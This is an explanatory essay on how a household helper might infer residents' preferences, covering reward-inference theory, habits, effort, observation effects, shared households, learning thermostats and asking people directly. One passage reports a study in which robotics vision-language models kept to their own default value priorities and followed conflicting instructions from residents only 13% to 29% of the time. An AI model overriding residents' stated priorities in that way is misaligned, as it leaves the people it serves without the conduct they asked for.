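Hana's mug shows how this works with ordinary explanations and probabilities. All the figures here are invented.

| Explanation | Leaves the mug on an ordinary night | Takes it down when going to the kitchen anyway | Fetches it back if someone else takes it down |
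|---|---|---|---|
| She wants it there | 95% | 5% | 70% |
| She is saving a walk | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| She never thinks about it | 95% | 20% | 5% |

Suppose a helper gives each explanation a one-third chance, then sees the mug on the desk 30 nights in a row. All three explanations predict this equally well, so seeing it doesn't change their probabilities, as with Nadia's voucher.

On the 31st night, Hana goes down to the kitchen for a hot-water bottle and takes the mug with her. The probabilities of her doing this if she wants the mug where she usually leaves it, if she was saving a walk, and if she never thinks about it are in the ratio 5 to 90 to 20. The 30 ordinary nights before couldn't distinguish between these explanations, but now there is a 4% chance that she wants it there, a 78% chance that she was saving a walk, and a 17% chance that she never thinks about it.

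If Hana goes down without the mug instead, the probability that she is saving herself a walk drops to 5%, but the other two explanations remain close, at 51% and 43%. They would be easier to tell apart if a visitor carried the mug to the kitchen and Hana fetched it back before bed. The probability that she wants it on the desk would then rise to about 94%.

Suppose having the helper carry the mug down each night is worth 2 to Hana if she was saving a walk, 0 if she never thinks about it, and −6 if she wants it there. At the start, the average is (2 + 0 − 6) ÷ 3, or about −1.3, so the helper should leave the mug alone. After she takes it down herself, the average rises to about 1.3, and the helper should start carrying it down for her.

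The helper needs to know whether Hana wants the mug on the desk, but not whether she left it there to save a walk or because she wasn't thinking. Carrying it down is welcome in the first case and harmless in the second.

### Why a more capable model doesn't help

It is tempting to think that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out Hana's reason from the 30 ordinary nights. Skalse and Abate give a short proof that it couldn't. Let f be the process that turns wants into behaviour, and let h be any calculation the machine performs on that behaviour. If two sets of wants, R₁ and R₂, lead to the same behaviour, then

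f(R₁) = f(R₂), and therefore h(f(R₁)) = h(f(R₂))

The machine receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same output. The proof places no limit on h, so this applies to a model that could prove any theorem in mathematics as much as to a pocket calculator.

A more capable model can still do better in practice. It may detect more details, such as a coaster under the mug, which amounts to having more data. It may also start with better odds than one-third each because it has learned more about people in general, but that is only a better population baseline.

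### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

The 30 nights were uninformative because all three explanations gave the same 95% chance that the mug would be left on the desk. Suppose the helper's designer had guessed that someone who never thinks about a mug leaves it there only 90% of the time. Each ordinary night would then multiply the odds that Hana wants it there, rather than never thinking about it, by 0.95 ÷ 0.90. The odds would rise by a factor of 5 after 30 nights and 130 after 90 nights. The helper would be almost certain solely because the designer's guess was off by five points, and more data would make it more confident.

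Skalse and Abate think no model of human behaviour will ever be completely right, so they studied the effects of errors in these models. They found that a method that assumes people choose perfectly can't safely tolerate any error in that assumption. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate more. If the helper only needs to find the best plan, the model can be wrong in many ways, as long as the person's most likely action in each situation is the best one. A resident who forgets to turn off the heating more often than she remembers doesn't meet this condition.

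Other errors are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024) had already concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In the later paper they prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount, or about what a person's actions lead to, can have this effect. They prove that small errors in the observed policy can too, but only for people who care very little about anything in the environment. They think such cases are unlikely, and a mistake about someone who hardly cares would probably do little harm.

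The discount rate is especially worrying because people don't seem to have a fixed one. Psychologists often find that people discount hyperbolically, meaning a short delay matters a lot when it starts now and much less when it starts next month. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, so the person buys the membership. Afterwards, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so they go home instead.

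No fixed discount can explain this behaviour given these scores. An observer who assumed a fixed discount would have to conclude that the person enjoyed buying memberships. In the same way, a household helper could see someone buy storage boxes for the loft and never fill them, and wrongly conclude that they enjoy buying boxes.

Skalse and Abate prove that, even with the right kind of discounting, people's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them. Part of the difficulty is deciding what "best" means for someone who wants to exercise on Monday and no longer wants to on Tuesday.

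A helper can also be wrong about what a person believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour leaves a person's beliefs about the world undetermined, as well as their goals. Hana might want her mug in the kitchen but leave it upstairs because she thinks the dishwasher is still running. If she learned that it had finished, she would bring the mug down without any change in what she wanted.

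### Watching people in different circumstances

Amin and Singh gave the most direct reply to the older results about ambiguity. They proposed changing the environment and watching again when one environment isn't enough. In their example, someone in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. They may care only about x, or they may also like square y, which is on the way. Moving the walls separates these explanations. In one maze the person chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows roughly how much they value y compared with x.

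If the experimenter can change anything, 19 experiments are enough to learn how much a person values each of 64 states, to an accuracy of about 1%. In the first experiment, the experimenter pairs up the states and offers a choice within every pair at once, which halves the candidates for the best state. Six such rounds find the best state, and six more find the worst. The experimenter then offers each of the other states against a gamble between the best and the worst, and uses seven rounds of halving to find the odds at which the person is indifferent.

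Nobody could do this in a home. It would mean asking Hana to choose between leaving her mug where it is and tossing a coin that would bring either her ideal evening or a burst pipe. Amin and Singh call unlimited control unrealistic, and they tested a version in which the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. The best method using a single maze still gave a reward estimate that was off by more than 5 points for at least one square, when the top reward was 10. Choosing a series of informative mazes worked better.

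Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that observing someone under two sufficiently different sets of conditions typically determines the reward, apart from an added constant, if the person makes mistakes in the way the formula assumes. Some of these changes in conditions happen at home without anyone arranging them, as when a lift breaks down, a guest stays for a week or the family moves house. But the method assumes that the person's wants stay the same, and people who move house often change their minds about where things should go.

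A helper could also compare Hana with other people instead of waiting for her circumstances to change. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that observing several people can identify the reward if their environments differ enough and they all want the same thing. It is reasonable to assume that pilots landing a plane want the same thing, but idiosyncratic wants differ between people by definition. Watching other households might still show how far people will generally walk to put a mug away, which would improve the helper's model of how Hana chooses.

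None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because the anti-rational explanation predicts the same behaviour in every environment and for every person.

### Adding psychology, or settling for less

Building in assumptions about how people think does answer these objections. Researchers have modelled people who discount hyperbolically, avoid risk or are uncertain about their situation. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors and a more accurate one reduced them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that much of this work treats people's behaviour as fixed, and instead studies someone who is still learning. This approach could suit a resident who has just moved in and hasn't yet found out which cupboard is convenient.

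Better psychology should help with common failings such as forgetfulness. It is less useful for deciding whether one woman's trip to the jewellery box was a lapse, because the general rate of lapses doesn't show which actions are lapses. Learning the psychology from the same behaviour as the wants leaves the wants undetermined, so the assumptions about psychology have to come from other sources, such as experiments or people's own explanations.

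Many researchers no longer try to find the true reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for example, looks only for one that leads to approximately the same behaviour. This can work very well. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the overall quality of suggested routes by 16% to 24%, and they know of no larger published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning.

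Google Maps suggests routes of the kind people already take, so it can work well without information about whether they avoid a hill because of the climb or the view. But a household helper is most useful when it does things the resident doesn't do herself. If it starts carrying Hana's mug downstairs, whether she is pleased depends on why she left it on the desk.

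## How do habit, effort and other residents distort what behaviour shows?

Hana may have left her mug on the desk one night because she was tired, the next night because she had left it there before, and by the thirtieth night for no reason at all. The theorems on ambiguity prove that even a perfect observer can remain unsure what she wants, but we can't learn from them how often people's behaviour at home departs from their wants. People act out of habit, put up with things that would be a nuisance to fix, change what they do when somebody is watching, and share their homes with others.

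### Habit

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students watches that chimed every hour and had them write down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. Seventy students did this for one day and 209 others for two. A behaviour counted as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of behaviours in the first study and 43% in the second. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, put the figure at about 45% for students and other adults.

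The share varied a great deal with the kind of behaviour, as the second study shows.

| Behaviour | Share of all diary entries | Share of these that were habits |
|---|---|---|
| Washing, dressing and grooming | 4% | 88% |
| Going to sleep and waking | 3% | 81% |
| Television, music, news and games | 14% | 54% |
| Eating, drinking and cooking | 7% | 46% |
| Cleaning, including laundry and dishes | 1% | 21% |

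The low figure for cleaning is partly due to the definition, which only counts things done daily. Scrubbing the bath in the same way every Saturday for ten years wouldn't count. The students also did very little cleaning.

In the first study, students were thinking about what they were doing during 40% of their habits and 70% of their other behaviours. In the second, they rated habits as less important to their goals, by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and as less informative about what sort of person they were. They also gave lower ratings to other people and to the situation as reasons for a habit. It would therefore be a mistake for a helper to treat the things a resident does most often as the things she cares about most. (The ratings can mislead in the other direction too. Few people would call brushing their teeth an important personal goal, but most would object if a robot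 threw away the toothbrush.)

Habit can keep people doing something they dislike. In a 2011 experiment by David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues, people at a cinema got a box of popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People without a habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate less when it was stale. Those who habitually ate it there ate about as much either way, although they disliked the stale popcorn. Someone who only watched them eat would have concluded that they didn't mind it.

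Habits that go against people's intentions seem to account for a minority of everyday behaviour. In *How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), 105 people in Britain and Australia answered questions on their phones six times a day for a week. They reported what they were doing, whether habit had prompted it, and whether they intended to do it. Habit had triggered 65% of the behaviours, and 76% were in line with the person's intentions. According to AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study*, 46% were both, which leaves 19% that were triggered by habit but not in line with intentions.

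| | In line with intention | Not in line with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by habit | 46% | 19% |
| Not triggered by habit | 30% | 5% |

People therefore intended about 71% of what they did out of habit (46 ÷ 65), compared with 86% of everything else (30 ÷ 35). This supports learning by watching, since most habits match what people mean to do. But a helper that assumed every habit was intended would be wrong almost three times in ten, and seeing a habit again wouldn't correct the mistake. The 71% may also be too high, because people who are asked whether they meant to do what they're doing have some reason to say yes.

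A single deliberate act can be better evidence of what someone wants than many habitual ones. Suppose a woman moves her kitchen bin from under the sink to beside the back door. Over the next two weeks she carries vegetable peelings to the sink 30 times, stops, and turns round. A helper that counted trips would put the bin back under the sink. It should give more weight to her decision to move the bin, but it can do that only if it can tell which of her actions were deliberate.

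People can also intend to do something without wanting things to be that way. A man may intend to eat dinner standing at the counter because the table is covered in laundry, even though he would rather sit.

### What people put up with

People usually do a household job when the result is worth more to them than the effort. If they leave it undone, an observer learns only that the effort outweighed the result. Suppose it would take Hana 25 minutes to iron her sheets, and she never does. Ironed sheets might be worth 24 minutes of her time, or only two, or she might prefer them unironed because they feel softer. She would behave the same way in all three cases. But a robot that does the ironing removes her effort, so it should iron the sheets in the first case, needn't bother in the second, and shouldn't in the third.

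In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that household appliances removed much of the drudgery of housework but saved housewives less time than one might expect. This was partly because families began to expect cleaner clothes and washed them more often, and partly because housewives took over work that servants and commercial laundries had done. Watching a family wear the same shirts for days before they had a washing machine would have revealed little about how often they would choose to wash them afterwards. We can't tell whether the family had always wanted cleaner shirts or came to want them once washing was easy. A household robot could change people's standards in the same way, which would make years of earlier recordings a poor guide to what they want.

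Knight (2012), in *Response Thresholds Predict Domestic Labor Conflict and Labor Allocation in Marital Dyads*, comes close to measuring the difference between minding a mess and doing something about it. In a survey of 155 American married couples, people rated how much it would bother them if somebody left a job undone. For two other measures, they looked at photographs of messes, such as an overflowing bin, and said whether or when they would be bothered enough to deal with them. Correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.36 to 0.84. The lowest correlation is consistent with many people minding a mess and leaving it anyway, though some of the difference between measures may come from using photographs instead of words.

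Residents would probably like their homes tidier, on average, than they keep them, and a designer might assume this to correct for effort. But ethnographers found that some clutter is there because its owner hasn't decided what to do with it, and a robot that cleared it would leave that decision unmade.

### Behaving differently when watched

In a 2013 paper, Daniel Schwartz and colleagues reported sending electricity customers weekly postcards to tell them that they were in a study. The postcards offered no advice or reward. The customers used about 2.7% less electricity than a comparison group, and the difference disappeared when the postcards stopped. A survey suggested that the postcards had made them think more about their electricity use.

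A change of 2.7% would hardly matter to a robot learning where cups go, but these customers had only a meter, which they had lived with for years and which couldn't see them. In the Helsinki Privacy Experiment (2012), by contrast, Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put video cameras and microphones in ten volunteers' homes and logged their use of computers, phones and television. The participants gradually got used to the surveillance, even when they disliked it, but after six months they still reported doing things to protect their privacy.

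Waiting until residents get used to a robot may not be enough, because a resident who looks relaxed on film may have stopped worrying about the camera or may have moved her private life to a room without one. All ten households had also volunteered. The distortion is probably greatest in the things people least want others to know, so behaviour could change little on average while most private wants stay hidden.

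People can behave differently in company even when they have nothing to hide. Wood and colleagues found that students thought more about what they were doing when other people were involved, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger study. A resident might put her shoes on the rack when the robot is in the hall and leave them on the mat when it isn't. She may want them on the rack, or she may be doing what she thinks a tidy person would do.

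### The person who acts first

Alberts, Tracy and Trethewey (2011) explain in *An Integrative Theory of the Division of Domestic Labor* how one resident can conceal another's standards without either intending it. Their theory draws partly on research on bees. When honey runs low, the bees most sensitive to the shortage start making more. Supplies then seldom fall far enough to prompt the others to start, so a few bees do most of the work.

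In one household example, one partner is bothered when the rubbish nears the rim of the wastebasket, and the other only when it spills onto the floor. The first partner always empties the basket in time, so the second may never empty it. With practice, the first becomes the expert on rubbish, and both come to think of it as that person's job. The same thing can happen with laundry, clutter and dirty floors.

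Even a small difference in how much rubbish two people tolerate can produce a very unequal division of work. Suppose Iris empties the kitchen bin when it holds between four and six days' rubbish, with every point in that range equally likely. Ben's limit varies in the same way between five and seven days. On average, he would wait only one day longer than she does. But whoever reaches their limit first empties the bin, so if the limits vary independently, Ben empties it only one time in eight.

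A helper that judged by who emptied the bin would conclude that Ben hardly cares about it. If it judged by how full the bin was when he emptied it, it would overestimate how much he cares. Ben gets to empty the bin only when his limit happens to be low, so it then holds about 5.3 days' rubbish on average, although his average limit is six days. The helper would learn more from the fortnight when Iris is away.

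Alberts and colleagues quote a husband who told his wife that he had never asked her to mop the floor twice a week and didn't care whether she did. He was presumably telling the truth, but his remark doesn't show how he would feel about a floor that nobody had mopped for two months. He may not know himself as long as his wife keeps mopping.

Knight's survey was the first test of this theory with married couples. The couples had been married for 20 years on average and reported how long each spouse spent on nine household jobs. Wives who were more easily bothered did a larger share of the housework, as did wives whose husbands were less easily bothered, but both effects were small. A one standard deviation difference in the wife's threshold went with a 0.12 standard deviation difference in her share. The figure for the husband's threshold was 0.11, which was not statistically significant by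 the usual standard.

The theory fitted individual jobs better. For eight of the nine, people who were more easily bothered when the job needed doing did more of it, and for four, their partner's threshold mattered too. But how easily wives were bothered made little difference to how much they vacuumed or took out the rubbish, whereas husbands who were more easily bothered did more of both. Custom seems to decide a good deal of who does what, so a robot that sees a woman vacuuming every day can't infer much about how much a dirty floor bothers her.

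A helper would learn more from overhearing arguments. *Testing Thresholds in the Integrative Theory of the Division of Domestic Labor* (Riforgiate, 2011) studied roommates instead of married couples. Knight cites it as evidence that roommates argue more when they see a larger difference in their thresholds. In Knight's own survey, people who were less easily bothered were more likely to say that their partner pressed them about housework while they withdrew from the discussion. A helper that overheard this would at least learn that somebody wanted the work done.

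But many couples don't argue. Knight found that people who thought it was easier to do a job themselves than to ask for help were more likely to report that both partners avoided the subject. In such a home, a woman may clean the bathroom every week while wanting her husband to do it. The robot would have no evidence of what she wants, because she does the cleaning herself and the couple don't talk about it.

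### Two people, one set of choices

Economists face a similar problem when studying household budgets. They can often observe what a couple buys and how many hours each partner works, but not who benefits from most of the purchases. For a long time they treated the couple as a single person with a single set of wants. In 1988 the economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed the collective model, in which each partner has their own wants and the couple reaches an efficient outcome, meaning that no other arrangement would make one partner better off without making the other worse off.

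In the simplest version, each partner cares only about their own spending and free time. The couple then behaves as if they had divided their unearned income between them and each had chosen the spending and free time they liked best, given their share. Economists call this division the sharing rule. Nobody sees it directly, but in 1992 Chiappori showed how to learn about it from working hours.

Take Nadia and Tom, who disagreed about the pile on the hall table. In this model, Tom's wage affects how long Nadia works only because it changes her share. This gives an equation:

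effect of Tom's wage on Nadia's hours ÷ effect of unearned income on Nadia's hours = effect of Tom's wage on her share ÷ effect of unearned income on her share

Everything on the left of the equation is observable. Suppose Nadia works 12 minutes less a week when Tom's hourly wage rises by £1, and 0.6 minutes less for each extra £1 a week of unearned income. The ratio is 20, so a £1 rise in Tom's hourly wage adds as much to her share as £20 a week of unearned income would. We can generally work out how the share responds to wages and to income separately by using a matching equation for Tom and the way both ratios vary as wages and income change.

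An observer cannot tell from working hours how large Nadia's share of the household's money was to begin with. The observer might learn that she gets 60p of each extra pound, but not whether she started with £200 a week or £300. Each starting point implies somewhat different wants for both people in the household, and their working hours are consistent with all of them.

Most of what a household robot looks after is harder to deal with, because residents share it. Nadia can't have a clean hall floor while Tom has a dirty one. In 2009 Chiappori and Ivar Ekeland proved that many different combinations of individual wants and bargaining power lead to the same purchases in the general version of the model. They also proved that this ambiguity nearly always disappears if, for each person, there is at least one good they don't consume.

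Heating makes the difficulty easy to see. Suppose a couple sets the thermostat to a weighted average of the temperatures they each want.

| Nadia wants | Tom wants | Weight on Nadia's wish | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22°C | 18°C | 1/2 | 20°C |
| 21°C | 19°C | 1/2 | 20°C |
| 24°C | 18°C | 1/3 | 20°C |

Someone who sees the thermostat at 20°C every day can't tell which row is correct. But if Nadia sets it to 22 when Tom is away, and Tom sets it to 18 when Nadia is away, only the first row fits. For the same reason, a helper could learn a lot from a room that only one resident uses, if that person wants the same things there as in the rest of the house.

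The model's main assumption is that couples reach an efficient arrangement, but a couple in which the woman cleans the bathroom to avoid an argument may be a counterexample. Perhaps both would prefer that her husband clean it and she take over the cooking. If they never discuss this, their behaviour will show a division of chores that neither of them prefers.

### Which resident does the robot follow?

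Even a robot that knew what each resident wanted would have to choose when their wants conflicted. Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested how ten vision-language models used in robotics make such choices in *Robot Values*. They built 8,707 household scenes, each with a picture, some background and about seven possible actions that favour different values. In one scene, a robot is moving boxes into bins for donation or disposal when it finds the owner absorbed in a box of mementos. In another, a woman is crying in a hallway where somebody has spilled water, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her.

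By default, the models tended to give more weight to safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines) than to privacy. Yet Han and colleagues cite research in which worries about privacy made people less willing to interact with robots. A household helper that fits in with every routine will preserve habits people never intended as well as those they did. If it also neglects privacy, residents have more reason to hide things from it.

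The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When that value matched a model's own preference, the model chose a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. When the two conflicted, the figure fell to between 13% and 25%, compared with about 20% for picking at random. Even when a model could identify which value an action served, it followed a conflicting instruction only 16% to 29% of the time. A resident who told such a robot to put privacy first might therefore see no change in how it behaved.

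The fault seems fixable. Training one small model on part of the collection raised its score on conflicting instructions from 18% to 78%. Most of the ten models were small, so larger ones might do better without special training.

Language models wrote the scenes and the reactions of the people in them, and no real resident judged any of the actions. The instructions also named one value at a time, so they don't test what a robot should do when Nadia tells it to leave the hall table alone and Tom tells it to clear the table. But a model that keeps returning to its default preference would tend to settle that disagreement the same way in every home.

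### A house that programs itself

In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Mozer fitted his own home in Colorado with sensors and let it learn how to run itself. Mozer, in *The Neural Network House*, argued that home automation had never become popular because somebody has to program it, and people don't even want to program a video recorder. His house controlled its own heating, lighting, ventilation and hot water. It tried to keep the sum of two costs as low as possible:

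total cost = cost of energy + cost of discomfort

Much of what the heating system learned was when people would be at home. Mozer and his colleagues compared it with three conventional ways of controlling the heating, and its total cost was reliably lower, whether they gave more weight to comfort or to energy and whether the residents' comings and goings were regular or irregular. The result is impressive, but it mostly shows that a system can learn a fact about residents by watching them. Their comings and goings don't show how much discomfort they would accept to save a given amount of energy, so the researchers had to decide that themselves.

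The lighting system came closer to learning what residents wanted. It treated a resident's use of the switch as a sign of discomfort, and it sometimes tried a dimmer setting to save energy. If nobody turned the lights up, it counted the dimmer setting as acceptable. This is a clever way to avoid asking questions, but it fails to distinguish being content from not bothering to get up. Someone reading on the sofa might like more light, but not enough to walk across the room for it. The system would count the dimmer setting as acceptable to her, and might then try an even dimmer one.

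The system also influenced Mozer. He later described feeling uneasy about staying late at work, knowing that it had predicted his return and that the house would be warming up. If a resident starts coming home on time because of the heating, the system's predictions improve, but they partly reflect its own effect on him. Mozer was an unusual resident, though, since he had built the system and knew how his behaviour would affect its predictions.

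### The learning thermostat

In 2011, Nest began selling a thermostat that built a schedule from the changes people made by hand and used a motion sensor to turn the heating down when the house seemed empty. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman interviewed 23 people about living with one, and ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks.

Most people in Yang and Newman's study liked the thermostat, but they found its learning less useful and less intuitive than they had expected. The two main problems were that the thermostat couldn't recognise the intention behind what people did and that people had trouble understanding how it worked. Some found ways to work around it.

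The first problem arises when, for example, a woman with flu turns the heating up to 23°C on a Tuesday evening. The thermostat has no record of the flu and may treat 23°C as what she wants on Tuesdays. If she shares the house, it also has no record of who turned the dial. The resident who feels the cold first will turn the heating up, just as Iris is the one who empties the bin, so the schedule may mostly reflect that resident's preferences.

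The second problem makes the first worse. Someone who doesn't know which changes the thermostat will learn from may stop making small adjustments in case it learns the wrong thing. Or she may make changes she doesn't want in order to undo something it learned earlier. In either case, her use of the dial is no longer good evidence of how warm she wants to be.

Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark a change as an exception. The woman with flu could then turn up the heating and press a button to say it was only for tonight. That would take her a second, and the thermostat couldn't get that information from the dial.

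In a later and much larger study, *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), Alec Brandon and colleagues installed smart thermostats in a random selection of homes in two field experiments and followed energy use for 18 months. They found little evidence that the thermostats saved energy. Almost four million records of what the thermostats and their users did suggested that people's adjustments had cancelled out much of the expected saving.

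These adjustments don't necessarily mean that the thermostats predicted residents' preferences wrongly. The thermostats may have kept the heat lower to save energy when residents preferred to be warm. Energy use is also a poor measure of how well a thermostat predicts what people want. People who found it a nuisance to get out of bed and turn up an old thermostat may use more energy once they can do it from their phones, because they now get the temperature they wanted.

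## What does asking recover, and what does it cost?

A robot that talks could ask a woman why she turned up the heating and learn that she had flu, which a thermostat can't detect. One question would also reveal what Nadia's voucher is for, and perhaps why Hana leaves her mug on the desk. But asking works only if people can say what they want, and every question takes some of their time and patience.

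### Reasons people can give

People can usually give sensible reasons for where they put things. For *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, researchers had 63 people drag objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rate twelve statements about how they had decided. The statements covered four reasons for choosing a place:

- it suits the layout of the room
- it keeps things the person often uses within reach
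- it puts related things together
- other people would expect to find the thing there

The researchers turned a person's ratings into four weights that add up to 1. A computer then searched for the arrangement with the highest total:

score = w₁ × layout + w₂ × reach + w₃ × related things + w₄ × expectation

One participant's weights were 0.40 for reach and 0.18 for related things, and another's were 0.21 and 0.30. Suppose a spice jar scores 0.9 for reach and 0.4 for being near related things on the counter, and 0.5 and 0.9 in the spice cupboard, and the other two reasons favour neither place. The weighted total is higher for the counter with the first person's weights (0.43 to 0.36) and for the cupboard with the second's (0.38 to 0.31).

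The researchers tested this on only four people. In the kitchen, the computer put eight out of ten objects where one person had put them and nine out of ten where another had. In the living room, it matched the other two people on six and four objects out of ten. Judging by how much participants' arrangements overlapped, two people picked at random would have agreed on about five objects in ten in the kitchen and three or four in the living room. The computer therefore did better than copying a stranger's arrangement, at least in the kitchen, but the questionnaire may not be the reason. The computer also used placements from an earlier task to estimate where each object usually goes, and the researchers don't report how well it would have done with weights from somebody else's questionnaire.

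The four weights also leave out details about a household. One participant, explaining in their own words why the kitchen island should stay clear, mentioned a toddler. Another preferred a drawer for the spice jars because of height. A robot couldn't infer either detail from a weight of 0.40 for reach.

### Do people know why they choose?

The best-known case against trusting people's explanations is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

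Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have influenced them, much as an onlooker would. Their explanations are right only when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible.

This is a bigger problem for a helper that asks for reasons than for one that asks where things go. A woman may say that her mugs live on the left because that side is nearer the kettle, when a previous tenant kept mugs there and she never moved them. She is still right about where the mugs go, but a robot that acted on her reason might move the teapot to the left as well.

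More recent experiments suggest that people know more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then said how much each feature had mattered, and the researchers compared their answers with weights calculated from their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in another, though it was only 0.57 when people chose between films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Among the rest, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

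The researchers also showed each person's choices to someone else and offered money for accurate guesses about what had mattered. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, so in this rare direct comparison, asking people worked better than watching them.

The study doesn't show that asking people would reveal more than a machine could infer from the same choices. The researchers calculated the correct answers from those choices, so a machine that did the same calculation would score perfectly by definition. The participants could also see the nine features throughout, which made the influences on their choices easy to notice, whereas a resident has no such list for her kitchen.

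### Where the 70% comes from

Experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they describe how they do something, according to Yates, Feldon and Clark in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats the figure for "analytical and critical decisions". People often quote it as 70% of steps. If that were right and residents did the same, asking would recover less than a third of what they know.

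Two studies of surgeons show how much this distinction matters. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy and asked them to describe the procedure as thoroughly as they could. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) used much the same method with three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the neck that lets a patient breathe.

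| What the surgeons left out, on average | Colonoscopy | Cricothyrotomy |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | 48% | 51% |
| How to do it | 65% | 87% |
| Decisions | 65% | 73% |

So the surgeons left out about half of the steps and roughly 70% of the decisions, although the cricothyrotomy list contained only five decisions.

To find out what was missing, the researchers interviewed surgeons in detail and drew up a full list. In the later study, the surgeons described 44% of the items when they recalled the procedure freely and 66% when the interviewer prompted them. Good questions therefore recovered a lot of what an open request had missed, but they took a long time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of one procedure took about 30 hours. The lists include only what at least one surgeon could put into words, so the surgeons may have left out even more than the table shows.

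Residents may well leave out the same kinds of thing as the surgeons did. Someone who asks a helper to change the towels will probably not mention how to fold the clean ones, or how worn a towel has to be before it is used for the dog. But six surgeons are poor evidence about households, and telling someone where the cups go is much easier than explaining a colonoscopy.

### Answers that the question creates

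Sometimes a person has no preference until somebody asks. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference as they answer, and that different questions lead to different preferences. If he is right, we can't say that either the choice or the price shows what these people really wanted.

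In 2003 Dan Ariely and colleagues asked students whether they would buy things such as wine and a keyboard at a price based on the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered more, in some cases about three times as much as those with low numbers. Yet the students ranked the items sensibly, offering more for a better wine than for a cheaper one. The researchers called this combination "coherent arbitrariness".

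Schilbach's MIT lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (2020) covers this experiment and Nisbett and Wilson's work. A helper could easily confuse the two problems in the lecture's title. An inaccessible preference is one the person has but can't report, such as how a bedspread should hang, while a malleable preference depends on how somebody asks.

Suppose a helper asks a resident whether she wants her hand towels folded in halves or thirds, which she has never thought about. She says thirds, perhaps only because the helper mentioned thirds last. To find out whether she already had a preference, the helper could show her towels folded both ways a few weeks later, in the opposite order. If she picks thirds again, it is reasonable to call that a want, though she may just be remembering her earlier answer. If she picks halves, she probably had no preference when the helper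 first asked.

The helper can still use her first answer to decide how to fold the towels. If it folds them in thirds for a year, she might come to object to halves. But a study that scored the helper on her first answer would credit the helper with discovering a preference it had helped create.

The wording of the question matters more when something might be thrown away. A helper could ask the man with the microwave on his hall table which things can go, or which things he wants to keep. If he hasn't decided about the microwave, he might not mention it in either answer, and a helper that had asked only what to keep would take it to the tip.

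### Questions during the chores or afterwards

Hu and colleagues compared how people felt about three ways of teaching a robot. Their 18 participants, aged 19 to 33, put away three boxes of five objects in a laboratory furnished like a home. In one round, they told the robot whatever they thought it should know. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished. In the third, it asked through smart glasses while they were tidying, as EgoAsk is meant to. Participants rated each round on seven-point scales, with higher numbers meaning a greater burden.

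| | Teaching at will | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to think back to what they had been doing | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload did not differ significantly, so asking shifted effort more than it reduced it. When the robot asked the questions, people no longer had to guess what it needed to know. Questions during the task also meant they didn't have to think back. These questions may have interrupted people more, but the evidence for that is weak. One participant said they would rather put up with a few interruptions than keep worrying about what they had forgotten to teach.

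In the interviews, a single question was also enough to bring out information that each of two participants hadn't volunteered. One hadn't thought of explaining which cups were for which drinks. Another said that how they used a laptop, and where it usually stayed, were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own".

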